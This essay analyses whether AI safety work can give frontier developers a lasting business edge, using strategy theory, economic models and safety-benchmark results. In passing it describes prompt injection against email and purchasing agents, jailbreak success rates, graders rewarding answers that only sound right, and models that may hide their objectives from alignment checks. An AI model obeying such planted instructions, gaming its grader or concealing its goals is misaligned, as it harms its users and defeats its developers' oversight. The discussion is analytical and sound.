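# Can safety competence become a lasting competitive advantage for frontier AI developers?

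## What safety competence is and when a competitive advantage lasts

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual American and British examples. Microsoft trains its own models and also sells other companies' models, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. All of these companies put some effort into making their models behave as intended and resist misuse. A developer's safety competence consists of the people, methods, data, tools and routines it uses to do this.

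Developers differ in how much they spend on safety. If buyers pay more for a safer model and rivals cannot match it, the spending pays for itself. If rivals catch up within months, or buyers do not care, a developer that spends heavily must do so out of conviction or because a law requires it. Strategy scholars have theories about when a skill earns lasting profit, but most of these theories predate large language models and only partly fit the AI industry.

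### The parts of safety competence

Much of the work begins after a model has learned to predict text. In alignment training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, has people or another model grade its attempts, and adjusts it towards the answers that earned high grades. Grading is the hard part, because a model rewarded for pleasing its grader can learn to give answers that only sound right. A developer that has seen this happen knows to look for it.

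Evaluation means testing the model before and after release. Staff and outside testers try to get it to help with a weapon, break into a computer system or deceive its user, and they record how often they succeed. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Misuse filters are separate models, usually smaller, that check the main model's inputs and outputs and stop conversations that look like requests for help with, say, a nerve agent. A stricter filter misses fewer attacks but blocks more legitimate requests, such as a chemistry student's, which leads to complaints from paying customers.

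Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model to find out why it produced an answer and whether its outputs conceal anything. It is closer to basic research than the other kinds of safety work. Security protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its filters. In incident response, staff detect abuse in live traffic, close accounts, fix the weakness and tell the people who were harmed.

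These activities inform one another. For example, an attack found in live traffic can become a test case within days and training data within weeks. Many of the methods are published, so a good deal of the competence must lie in how quickly and reliably a developer applies what it learns from one activity to the others.

### Who benefits from safety work

Customer safety means reducing harms to the paying customer, such as errors, data leaks and hijacked agents. For example, a law firm loses money if its AI research assistant invents a court case, and a retailer loses money if its purchasing agent obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's web page. Third-party safety means reducing harms to people outside the sale, including catastrophic harms. If a model helps someone design a pathogen, the victims are not the developer's customers, and the person who asked for help would pay more for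 a model without a filter.

A market may well reward developers for preventing harm to their customers but not for preventing harm to third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes harm to third parties as a typical market failure, in which the cost of developing a product leaves out part of its cost to society. It adds that incentives are even weaker when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, instead distinguishes harms by how often they occur. It accepts that reducing some risks gives a company an edge, but argues that catastrophic risks are so rare and uncertain that work on them brings no substantial or reliable advantage. The two distinctions don't fully match, because a catastrophe could ruin customers too, yet they couldn't see from year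 to year that a developer had made it less likely.

If courts make developers pay for harm to people who aren't their customers, preventing that harm saves the developers money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) allows for a profit motive of this kind where the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it. Some safety skills also protect both customers and third parties. For example, a retailer's agent that ignores hidden instructions protects the retailer and the people whose addresses it would have leaked if hijacked. Research into whether a future model might deceive its developers is much less useful to current customers.

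Even when safety is worth a great deal to customers, the developer may collect only part of that value. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider of a language model sells to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it is not paid for the full benefit of its safety work. The model shows how a developer can lose part of the value it creates, but the result does not carry straight over to frontier developers, which compete with each other and sell products of their own.

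### What makes an advantage last

*Is Competitive Advantage Intellectually Sustainable?* (Lieberman, 2021) lists five possible meanings of "competitive advantage", including the highest profit in a market, an above-average profit and the lowest costs, and argues that the term is too ambiguous to serve as a concept at all. *Why Has It Been So Hard to Define Competitive Advantage?* (Barney, Mackey and Mackey, 2023) replies that measures of superior performance would have the same problem.

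Here, a company has a competitive advantage when it earns more profit than investors need to keep their money in the business, and earns it from something its rivals are not doing. The advantage is lasting if that extra profit survives rivals' attempts to copy or replace its source. Fast growth does not establish that a company has an advantage or that the advantage will last. A developer can also grow fast because its model writes better code rather than because of its safety competence.

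The resource-based view is the theory that lasting advantage comes from resources a firm holds and rivals cannot easily obtain. Jay Barney gave it its standard form in a 1991 article in the *Journal of Management*. Michael Porter's school, which dominated the 1980s, had explained profit by features of the industry, such as how hard it is to enter and how strong its buyers and suppliers are, whereas Barney looked inside the firm. He argued that a resource can support a lasting advantage if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute (the VRIN tests). *Renewing the resource-based view* (Helfat, Kaul and colleagues, 2023) lists patented technology, a unique culture and a strong brand as resources that can meet these tests, which cash does not.

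One safety skill is keeping an AI agent from obeying instructions planted in the material it reads. For example, an agent that handles email will eventually open a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A developer defends against it by collecting attacks, training the model to treat such text as information rather than orders, running automated attacks against each new version, and monitoring live use for attacks that get through.

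The skill is valuable to the extent that a lower rate of successful attacks lets a customer hand over work that a person would otherwise have to supervise. This applies to a company that wants an agent to pay invoices, but not to a speechwriter who uses the model for first drafts.

Rarity is harder to judge. Barney defines a resource as rare if too few firms hold it to produce perfect competition, in which rivalry removes all above-normal profit. In *Is the Resource-Based "View" a Useful Perspective for Strategic Management Research?*, Barney (2001) admits to having no theory that gives the number of firms. Any developer that sells agents has reason to work on prompt injection, so merely having a defence is not rare, though a markedly lower attack rate might be. Because so few companies are at the frontier, two or three could perhaps have the skill and still earn above-normal profits.

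Barney names three things that make a resource hard to copy. It may come from unique historical circumstances, as when a developer has collected a large store of real attacks by running agents for years. It may be unclear what produced it. For example, a team that changed the training data, the grading and the filters in the same month may not know which change worked. Or it may be socially complex, meaning that it depends on habits of cooperation between researchers, security staff and product engineers that no manager could write down.

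A rival that hires away a whole team of testers at the market rate may well close the gap, but the testers take most of the gain. They also take most of it if their current developer pays to keep them. Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997), in *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management*, repeat Barney's earlier argument that the price of an asset in a competitive market already includes the profit the asset will bring, unless the buyer is lucky or better informed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* mentions the "ever-growing pay packages" with which frontier developers attract talent, and some of the return on safety competence may be going into that pay.

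This skill looks most vulnerable to substitution. The customer can forbid the agent to write to outside addresses, run it in a sealed environment, have a person approve each payment, or buy a filter from a security firm. These measures don't make the model better at spotting an attack, and some make the agent less useful. But if they reduce the expected loss to a tolerable level, the customer has little reason to pay more for the safer model.

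Barney later added that a firm must also be organised to absorb and apply its resources (Kraaijenbrink, Spender and Groen, 2010, *The resource-based view*). For safety, this means the developer must build a defence into its product, give sales staff evidence for it to show buyers, and price it in the contract. If a developer's researchers publish a defence that its engineers never ship, rivals learn from the work but the developer earns nothing from it.

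### Advantage when the technology keeps changing

Barney holds that the resource-based view applies only while the rules of the game in an industry stay relatively fixed, a restriction that Kraaijenbrink and colleagues endorse. In AI, the rules do not stay fixed for long. A defence built for a chatbot needs rebuilding once the model can browse, spend money and direct other models. Helfat and colleagues describe research on chess tournaments in which traditional playing ability stopped being valuable once players could use AI, and a new ability to work with the machine distinguished the winners. Skill at attacking models by hand may likewise lose its value as automated attackers improve.

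Teece and colleagues wrote with such industries in mind. They had watched companies such as IBM, Texas Instruments and Philips accumulate valuable technology and guard it with patents, and had concluded that this was often not enough. In their view, the winners were firms that responded in time and could redeploy what they knew. They define a dynamic capability as a firm's ability to "integrate, build, and reconfigure internal and external competences" as its environment changes rapidly. They trace this ability to the firm's processes, its present position in technology, customers and partners, and the paths that its past choices leave open. *Explicating dynamic capabilities* (2007), a later article by Teece alone, introduced the better-known division into sensing, seizing and reconfiguring.

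For a safety team, sensing means noticing a new kind of failure early, perhaps from a few odd transcripts. Seizing means committing staff and computing time to a remedy before customers ask for one, and getting it into the product. Reconfiguring means moving people off the old problem, retiring tests that no longer suit current models and connecting teams that used to work separately. A developer that does all this well doesn't need any single defence to last. It could lose every lead within a year and stay ahead by producing the next one sooner. The idea of dynamic capability therefore appeals to people who believe in a lasting safety advantage, but it is hard to check from outside because a run of leads looks much the same whether it came from a capability, a bigger budget or luck.

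### The charge of circularity

The best-known objection to the resource-based view is that it is true by definition. Priem and Butler (2001) make this objection in *Is the resource-based view a useful perspective for strategic management research?* by substituting Barney's definitions into his main claim. A resource is valuable if it enables a strategy that makes the firm more efficient or effective. A firm has a competitive advantage if it is carrying out a value-creating strategy that no competitor is. The claim that valuable and rare resources bring competitive advantage then means little more than that a firm does better than its competitors if it has something rare that makes it do better, so no evidence could count against it.

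Barney replied in the same issue that any theory of strategy can be restated so that it is true by definition. Porter's, for example, becomes the statement that firms in attractive industries do well, where an attractive industry is one in which firms do well. Barney argues that a theory avoids this problem if at least some of its terms can be measured independently of the result. Porter's does, because an observer can assess the threat of new entrants without looking at anyone's profits. Barney says the same of imitation, since an observer can judge whether a resource arose from unique historical circumstances without looking at the firm's performance. He concedes that the value of a resource is determined outside the theory, by conditions in the market where the firm competes, and calls value the least developed term of the 1991 article.

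Priem and Butler (2001), in *Tautology in the resource-based view*, reaffirmed the charge of circularity and explored what follows from that concession. Kraaijenbrink and colleagues sort criticisms of the theory into eight groups and think it withstands five of them quite well, but circularity is not among the five. They regard the theory as more of a rule of thumb until somebody can determine what a resource is worth independently of the products it goes into. They also note that empirical studies give the theory only modest support.

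That verdict seems fair, and it means that the commercial success of a developer known for safety can't by itself show that its safety competence is valuable. Inferring the value of the competence from the success, and then using the competence to explain the success, is the circular reasoning that Priem and Butler describe. The evidence of value has to come from elsewhere, such as what buyers pay for a lower attack rate when two models are otherwise alike, or contracts that a developer lost after a safety failure. Imitation is easier to study, because an outsider can often note when one developer releases a defence and when the next one matches it.

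### What the imitation lag is worth

The time between a developer's safety improvement and rivals' matching it is the imitation lag. An illustration, with invented figures, shows how much depends on it. A safety programme costs $1 billion at the start. It then earns an extra $600 million at the end of each year until rivals copy it, when the extra profit stops. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and at a discount rate of 10% the first $600 million is worth 600/1.1, or about $545 million. If rivals copy the programme after *n* years, the extra profit has a present value, in millions of dollars, of

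600 × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ) / 0.1

| Copied after | Extra profit, in today's money | Gain or loss after the $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.55 billion | −$0.45 billion |
| 2 years | $1.04 billion | +$0.04 billion |
| 5 years | $2.27 billion | +$1.27 billion |

The programme breaks even if rivals take about 23 months to copy the improvement. If the extra profit were half as large, at $300 million a year, they would have to take more than four years. Slow buyers also reduce the return. If customers take a year to notice the improvement and rivals copy it after two years, the developer earns extra profit only in the second year, worth about $0.5 billion against a cost of $1 billion.

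In practice, copying is usually gradual, and how long it takes depends partly on how much rivals stand to gain. Helfat and colleagues report a formal model by Wibbens in which rivals make more attempts to displace long-lived resources, which also cost more to defend, so these resources can end up less profitable than short-lived ones. The calculation also assumes that a developer without the programme would keep its old profits. Once buyers expect a certain level of safety, a developer that falls below it loses sales. Spending on safety can then be worthwhile without giving any developer an advantage, as it is for car makers that fit seat belts.

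### Three views

People who disagree about whether safety competence is a lasting advantage are in effect putting different numbers into this sum. Some think it lasts because buyers pay for it and rivals stay behind, either because the skill is hard to copy or because the leader keeps renewing it. Others expect commoditization, in which a skill becomes so widely available that it no longer earns a premium. They can agree that buyers want safety, but they think the lag is short because methods spread and staff move.

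The third view is that safety is a handicap because it imposes a safety tax, the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, for instance by delaying a release for more tests while a less cautious competitor takes the customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes OpenAI's own Charter, which raises a similar concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

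The disagreement between these views can largely be tested against evidence. The main questions are whether customers pay more for a safer model and can identify it before they buy, how many months a lead lasts, and how large the safety tax is. Anyone who calls safety a handicap has to show that buyers pay too little to cover that tax. People who expect a lasting advantage and people who expect commoditization could agree on the payment and the tax but disagree about how long a lead lasts. The answers may also differ by type of safety work. Resistance to hijacking might earn a premium for a while, ordinary content filters might become standard, and preparation against catastrophe might remain a cost that no buyer repays.

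## The case that safety competence is a lasting advantage

Anthropic is the developer most closely associated with this view. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with six colleagues, partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In a *Fortune* profile, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that the founders had no idea how they would make money. They later found what he calls "synergies" between safety research and models that companies want to buy. He says, "Businesses value trust and reliability."

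Kate Jensen, a former head of sales who now runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers choose its model, Claude, because they trust it to do what they asked. She added that this shouldn't be a "massive enterprise differentiator" but that for now it is. Her concession suggests the advantage depends on rivals being unreliable and would end if they improved.

Amodei also argues that selling to companies gives a developer better incentives. Consumer businesses tend to earn money from users' attention, which rewards addictive products, whereas a company buying software wants it to work. But Anthropic largely shares these incentives with Google and Microsoft, which have sold software to companies for decades, and with OpenAI, which had more than a million business customers by late 2025.

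Anthropic's founders also hoped that competition over safety would start a "race to the top" in which rivals improved too. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), an essay drawn from a long profile of Amodei, the reasoning is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful developers build it, so a careful developer has to stay at the frontier. There it can hire the best alignment researchers, publish its practices and get lawmakers to listen. Rivals will see that the practices work and copy them.

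A safety practice no longer sets the leader apart once rivals have copied it. The leader could still have a lasting advantage if rivals copy only what they can see, such as a published policy, without acquiring the skill behind it, or if the leader keeps introducing new practices and earns its premium on the latest ones. Kahn notes that Anthropic itself took some of the principles it trains Claude on from rules that Google DeepMind had published for a chatbot. Dubach doubts that safety is a lasting advantage for Anthropic at its present size, and suggests that shared regulatory pressure could explain why rivals' safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's.

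Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, presents being a public benefit corporation as consistent with its commitment to safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company seeking investors has reason to do that, and the claim that safety is good for business is convenient because it lets Anthropic keep its mission without admitting that it requires sacrifice.

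### The argument in steps

The argument starts with customers giving AI agents more authority. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year and the agent fails at one in a thousand. If each failure costs $10 of an employee's time, the ten failures cost $100, and a model that fails half as often is worth an extra $50 a year. If the agent pays invoices and each failure costs $10,000, the same improvement is worth $50,000. These invented figures illustrate how the value of reliability rises in proportion to the damage a failure can do.

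Customers should therefore pay more for reliability as they delegate more. The $50,000 is an upper limit, though, and applies only to the difference between a model and the next best one. Kahn reports some testimony that buyers think this way. Nick Johnston, who leads a partnerships team at the software company Salesforce, said that the company's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Kahn also attributes much of Claude's success to its coding skill, which is a different advantage.

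Safety skill also builds up slowly inside teams, as staff learn from failures of their own models that outsiders never see. A good safety record then attracts buyers, as well as researchers who want to work on safety and who improve the record further. Dubach estimates that about fourteen researchers followed Amodei out of OpenAI. This process can also reverse. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, now a public company, is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

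Finally, new rules favour developers that have already done the work. Anthropic endorsed a California law that makes developers of powerful models disclose what they are doing to avert catastrophic risks. A developer that already tests for such risks and records the results can comply with little extra work, while a rival without those routines has to build them. In late 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was playing up dangers to win rules that it was best placed to meet. His accusation and the business case share the premise that rules favour developers with safety routines already in place. Both leave out the fact that a rule also narrows the gap between developers. Once they all meet the standard, nobody earns a premium for meeting it, so the early developer gains only for as long as its rivals take to comply.

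### What happens when failures cost more

Tsoy has modelled the first steps of this argument, in which costlier failures lead to more spending on safety. In one of his examples, several travel agencies use the same language model to answer customers, and it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agencies, not the model's provider, bear the cost of such accidents.

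The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains separately with the provider over the fee. Next, the agencies decide how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. Tsoy solves the model backwards, so that everyone chooses knowing how the others will respond.

An agency's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the safety penalty, which grows when accidents become more expensive. *N* is the effective amount of safety training data, which combines the agency's own data, *k*, with the provider's, *n*. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the provider's data, which fits the agency's task less well. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows, so if β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves accidents.

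Each extra unit of data costs the agency λ and saves it βbA/N^(1+β), where *A* is the amount of profit it loses when its unit cost rises by one. The agency adds data until the saving has fallen to λ, which happens when the total reaches

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

This is the total level of safety the agency aims for. The agency's share, *k*, is whatever the provider has not supplied, or zero if the provider has supplied enough.

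If *b* doubles and β is 0.5, the target rises by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59. Accidents become about 21% rarer, but each costs twice as much, so their total cost still rises by about 59%. The agency's own spending can rise faster than its target. If its target was 100 units and the provider supplies a fixed 40, the agency's share rises from 60 to about 119. This supports the claim that customers who delegate riskier work will spend more on safety.

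But a frontier developer is in the provider's position, and the provider's incentives are weaker. When the agencies add their own safety work to the model, extra safety work by the provider saves them money but doesn't make their service safer, because they cut back their own work to match. The provider recovers part of that saving through its fees. Its spending in this case doesn't depend on *b*, so when failures become costlier, only the agencies spend more. If the provider serves so many agencies that doing all the safety work itself is profitable, its spending does rise with *b*, but only up to the point where the agencies start adding their own.

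The provider may also spend less on safety than would be best for the industry, because it has already paid for the safety work when bargaining begins and each agency bargains only over its own gain. If the provider charges flat subscriptions, has equal bargaining power and faces a ρ of 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that, while the agencies are still topping up, it invests a quarter of what would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but none has a reason to pay for the others.

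People who expect a lasting advantage can reply that few customers can retrain a frontier model to resist hijacking. If so, the developer has to do that work, and does spend more on it when failure costs more. This argument seems right for some safety skills, though customers can add their own filters and human checks.

A more serious limit of the model as evidence for this view is that its main version contains only one provider. In an appendix, Tsoy considers several providers and finds that they invest the same amount but collect lower fees. If customers could switch freely between providers, competition would eliminate the providers' entire gain from serving them. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. Tsoy's model therefore gives a motive for investing in safety, but it can't show that one developer would stay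 ahead of the others.

### Why rivals may be slow to copy

A lasting lead requires something that rivals can't quickly build or buy. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compare a firm's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Spending is the flow from the tap, and forgetting and obsolescence are a leak. A rival can raise its spending immediately, but its know-how will take time to build up. A developer's safety budget this year is therefore a poor guide to its safety competence.

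Safety competence may be hard to build quickly, partly because haste increases the cost, an effect Dierickx and Cool call time compression diseconomies. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safety team learns in proportion to the square root of its yearly budget. Spending $100 million a year for two years then yields 20 units of know-how, while spending $200 million in a single year yields about 14. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, a later paper, presents a formal model that also derives the effect from diminishing returns to effort. In safety work, some of the delay comes from attackers. A developer has to release a defence, wait for attackers to find a way round it and then respond, and a rival can't shorten that wait by hiring more staff.

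An existing stock can also make it easier to add more, an effect Dierickx and Cool call asset mass efficiencies. A developer with a million labelled examples of attempted misuse can train a filter to flag suspicious conversations, so its analysts spend their time on the unfamiliar ones. A developer without those examples has to find its first ones by searching ordinary traffic by hand.

Assets may depend on one another too. Dierickx and Cool's example is that firms often get product ideas from customers' requests, so a firm without a service network will find it harder to develop technology. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, described a similar arrangement to Kahn. Anthropic removes some dangerous material from training data, uses other models to screen prompts and outputs, has testers look for weaknesses, and has a team that investigates suspicious users. That team has caught Chinese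 hackers and North Korean fraudsters using Claude. A rival could copy the screening models, but it would learn less from them without the investigators, who need many users to watch. Google and Microsoft may well be better placed than Anthropic here, since both run email and cloud services that criminals have attacked for many years.

The last obstacle to copying is uncertainty about what produced a success. Dierickx and Cool call this causal ambiguity, and Barney lists it too. Suppose that one developer's model rarely deceives its users. The cause might be the principles it was trained on, the order of the training stages or some accident of the data, so a rival that copies the published principles may get none of the benefit. The same uncertainty means the leader can't be sure of getting the same result from its next model.

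Dierickx and Cool's account also gives reasons to doubt that a safety lead would last. They think a leader whose know-how decays quickly can stay ahead if it can replenish that know-how more cheaply than its rivals can. But where know-how decays rapidly and haste is expensive, they consider a lead extremely hard to sustain, since the leader must keep rebuilding in a hurry. AI seems to fit this description well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. If a latecomer can use models to do years of research in months, haste may become less expensive, although the developer with the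 best research model would gain most from this.

Rivals could also find a substitute for a developer's safety competence. Xerox built a large service network for its photocopiers, and Canon made part of it obsolete by designing copiers that needed less service. Similarly, a rival that found a way to make hijacked agents harmless could reduce the value of another developer's skill at preventing hijacks.

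Barney (1989) argues in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, a comment printed with the article, that the cost of building such a stock must be weighed against what it earns. On his view, a firm that pays less than a resource is worth has been lucky or better informed, and Anthropic's early safety work may be a case of luck. Its founders invested out of conviction and, by Amodei's account, without a business plan, when nobody knew what companies would pay for reliability. Developers that invest now can see the same customers Anthropic sees, and they must bid against each other for researchers.

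### Reputation and the price of honesty

A buyer can't inspect most of a developer's safety work before signing a contract, so the developer could save money by promising careful testing and skipping some of it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask what would keep such a seller honest if no court enforced the promise. They assume that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, so their reasoning applies to xAI or Alibaba as much as to a company founded on safety. They also assume that when a seller cheats one buyer, all the others find out by the next period and will then buy from that seller only products whose quality they can check.

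Even then, a seller that only covers its costs will cheat, because it has no future profit to lose. Buyers know this and refuse to pay for anything better than the lowest quality they can verify. Honesty becomes worthwhile only if the price includes a premium above cost, and the premium the seller would forfeit is worth more than it would gain by cheating once. If the seller's output stays the same, the condition is

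premium per year / interest rate > saving from one year of cheating

Suppose a developer could save $300 million a year by skimping on tests, and the interest rate is 10%. It would keep testing properly if the premium buyers pay for safety brought in more than $30 million a year. If buyers took two years to notice the skimping instead of one, the premium would have to bring in more than $63 million a year. That delay matters in AI because a company whose agent has leaked its customers' data would often rather keep quiet than warn other buyers.

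The incentive to be honest also disappears if everyone knows when the seller will leave the market. Buyers would expect the seller to cheat in its last period, so they would pay no premium then. Without that premium to look forward to, the seller would have no reason to be honest in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Uncertainty about the end date prevents this, but a developer that is short of cash, or believes the next model will decide the race, may still care little about later sales.

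Klein and Leffler's argument supports the claim that buyers would pay extra to a developer with a good reputation, but it gives less support to the claim that the extra is profit. The premium attracts new sellers, who can't win customers by cutting the price because buyers would take a lower price as a sign of cheating. They compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if the firm's reputation is ruined, such as advertising and expensive premises. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral, and once competition has had its full effect, the premium provides only a normal return on it.

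A developer can earn more than that only if its reputation cost it less than the same reputation would cost a newcomer. Dierickx and Cool think this can happen, since customers' trust comes from a history of honest dealing and can't be bought. They quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that if you have to buy trust, "you already have some doubts about what you've bought". A newcomer to AI would need years in which its agents handled money and private data without a serious failure. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have been building such records too, so this barrier protects established developers from newcomers more than from each other.

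## The case that safety methods will become standard and cheap

If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can match any safety record that Anthropic builds, every large supplier will sell a safe model and none will earn extra for it. Nobody seems to have made this argument in full, so this section assembles it from the views of people who hold parts of it.

Josh Bersin's *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* (2026) compares frontier models to the relational databases of the 1990s and says the return on business AI comes from applications and data. In *The End of LLM Loyalty*, Clark quotes the head of a software company as saying that many buyers see language models "largely as commodities" and switch when another has a better price or speed. Both pieces are about models in general, while *AI Safety vs AI Scalability Is a False Dichotomy*, by Lightspeed, a venture capital firm with a stake in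 Anthropic, is more directly about safety. It describes two common safeguards, attacking one's own model to find weaknesses and filtering its responses, as "becoming table stakes". It also calls Anthropic a leader in interpretability, so Lightspeed evidently doesn't expect all safety work to become standard. The blogger mhdempsey, in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, thinks safety has already failed as a selling point, but blames slow releases and preachy models, which is closer to the view that safety is a handicap.

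### Developers give the methods away

Amodei openly shares Anthropic's safety research and regards it as a public good, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. The research includes interpretability and constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to judge its answers against written principles. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, its name for a safety framework, and that other companies followed within months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists features that such frameworks share, though xAI's relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most.

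Safety methods should spread faster than most other methods because developers have more to gain from sharing them. A developer that publishes a coding technique helps rivals take its customers and gets little in return. Publishing a safety technique also helps rivals, but if it prevents an accident at another company, the publisher avoids the public backlash and hasty regulation that might have followed.

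Developers still choose what to publish. A paper about a misuse filter can leave out the attacks used to train it or the settings that keep it from annoying customers. If a developer found that its safety lead was winning contracts, it would have a reason to publish less.

### Safe enough to buy

Buyers may treat resistance to hijacking as an entry condition, which a product must meet before they will consider it, or as a selling point, which they pay more for as they get more of it. A hypothetical example shows how much money depends on which it is.

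Suppose a company wants an agent to process its invoices, which would save $200,000 of staff time a year. The agent will receive 1,000 hostile messages a year, and each one that succeeds costs the company $5,000. If the company uses Developer A's agent, 0.4% of the messages will succeed against it, and the company will lose $20,000 a year. If it uses Developer B's agent, 3% will succeed, and the company will lose $150,000 a year. Serving this customer costs either developer $80,000 a year.

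Suppose the company's security department rejects any agent that falls for more than 1% of attacks and ignores differences below that limit. B's agent fails, and A can charge up to $200,000 because its only competition is the company's own staff. Then B cuts its agent's rate to 0.9%. Both agents pass, so the company buys the cheaper one, and competition pushes A's price down to $80,000. A earns nothing extra, even though its agent is still hijacked less than half as often as B's.

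A company that adds up its expected losses, however, would pay up to $25,000 more a year for A's agent. Successful attacks would still cost it $45,000 a year with B's improved agent, $25,000 more than with A's. The table gives the most profit A can make in a year from each kind of buyer.

| | B's agent falls for 3% of attacks | B's agent falls for 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer with a 1% limit | $120,000 | $0 |
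| Buyer who counts every loss | $100,000 | $25,000 |

Many buyers probably behave like the one with the limit, if only because small differences are hard to measure. A buyer would need to run about 4,000 test attacks on each agent to tell 0.4% from 0.9% with reasonable confidence. Clark says businesses need things such as audit trails, clear data policies and fewer invented facts from a supplier. These also look like a purchasing checklist, although Clark's article presents trust and reliability as ways for suppliers to stand out.

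Buyers can also tighten their limits. If the company later lets the agent pay invoices as well as process them, its security department may lower the limit to 0.5%. B then fails again, and A again earns extra profit until B catches up. So safety becomes a commodity only if suppliers improve faster than buyers raise their demands.

Most suppliers already pass easy safety tests, so a buyer who runs only those tests will see little difference between them. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that the vast majority of frontier models had mature defences when nobody was attacking them. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, almost never worked on the Claude models but worked on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 45% of cases. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request under one published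 jailbreak, but none had a perfect score when results were averaged over three.

### What capability brings by itself

If more capable models are automatically safer, developers get safety from work they would do anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far greater capability does make models safer. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

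They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most from model to model. This sum captured about 71% of the variation among the models, and they used it as each model's capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, a strong model at the time, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

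Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, −1 that it is reversed, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics scores of two American college admission tests. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

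| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
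| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by a model | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability, but these benchmarks mostly tested knowledge. GPQA, for example, is a science exam that counts as a safety benchmark only because researchers use it in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. More capable models tended to do worse at resisting jailbreaks and flattery. WMDP scores correlate negatively with capability almost by construction, since knowledge lowers the score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-5, which people may judge less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design a weapon.

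These correlations don't show that capability causes safety. Stronger models are often newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training, which would produce the same pattern. The correlations could also change. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the same researchers, notes that TruthfulQA scores came to track scale more closely as models got stronger, and predicts the same change for sycophancy. If this happened for all safety measures, the case for commoditization would get stronger with every generation of models.

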